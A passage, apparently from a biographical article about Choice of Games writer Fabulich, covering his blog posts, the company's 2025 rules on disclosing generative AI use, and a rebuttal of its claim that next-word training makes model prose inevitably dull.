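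Fabulich still writes for the company's blog. In January 2024 he announced larger advances for authors, because the company had become better at selling games and inflation had reduced the value of the old ones. A year earlier he had attributed the first general price rise in years to inflation. In May 2026 he wrote about accessibility. The games have no sound effects or complicated controls and work with the screen readers that blind people use, and that year the company had added a typeface intended for readers with dyslexia.

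### Rules on AI-written games

In July 2025 the company began asking authors who post unfinished games on its forum to say whether they had used generative AI. The notice, Choice of Games' *Now you can disclose whether your WIP uses AI*, recommends disclosure but doesn't require it. The forum's rules count Google Translate as generative AI and ask authors to mention Grammarly as well. Authors may use AI pictures in a draft if they replace them before publication. The company's three labels won't publish AI-generated art, code or prose because, according to the notice, nobody can be sure who owns the copyright.

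Some authors wanted clearer limits. One had used ChatGPT to research Regency hairstyles and perfumes and to translate a letter. Other members replied that research was probably acceptable if she checked it, but the discussion left her so uneasy that she decided to remove the material.

A separate Choice of Games page, *We Don't Use AI*, repeats the point about copyright and also argues that language models' writing must be dull, because they are trained to predict the next word and this training minimizes surprise. It adds that more computing power would only make the writing duller.

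This argument is wrong about how models are trained. A model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the lower the probability it gave to the word a human writer actually used, the worse its score. It scores best when its probabilities match the way people write. If writers use an odd word in some context one time in fifty, the model should give that word a probability of 2%, and a program that picks words according to those probabilities will use it just as often. The prose can still be flat if the program always picks the most likely word, or if later training rewards safe answers. The company may well be right that much AI fiction is dull, but the way models learn to predict words doesn't mean it has to stay dull.

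Neither text can be quoted as Fabulich's opinion. The page on AI is unsigned. The forum notice may be his, since a participant's reply includes an email notification from that week with his name on it, but the copy of the discussion containing that reply doesn't show who wrote each post. The rules also concern copyright and prose, a different subject from the AI goals that the list poster debated in 2000. Fabulich's ten most recent signed posts on the company's blog, from September 2022 to May 2026, cover subjects such as sales, saved games and authors' pay, and none is about AI. He also writes elsewhere, so he may have expressed a view on AI there.
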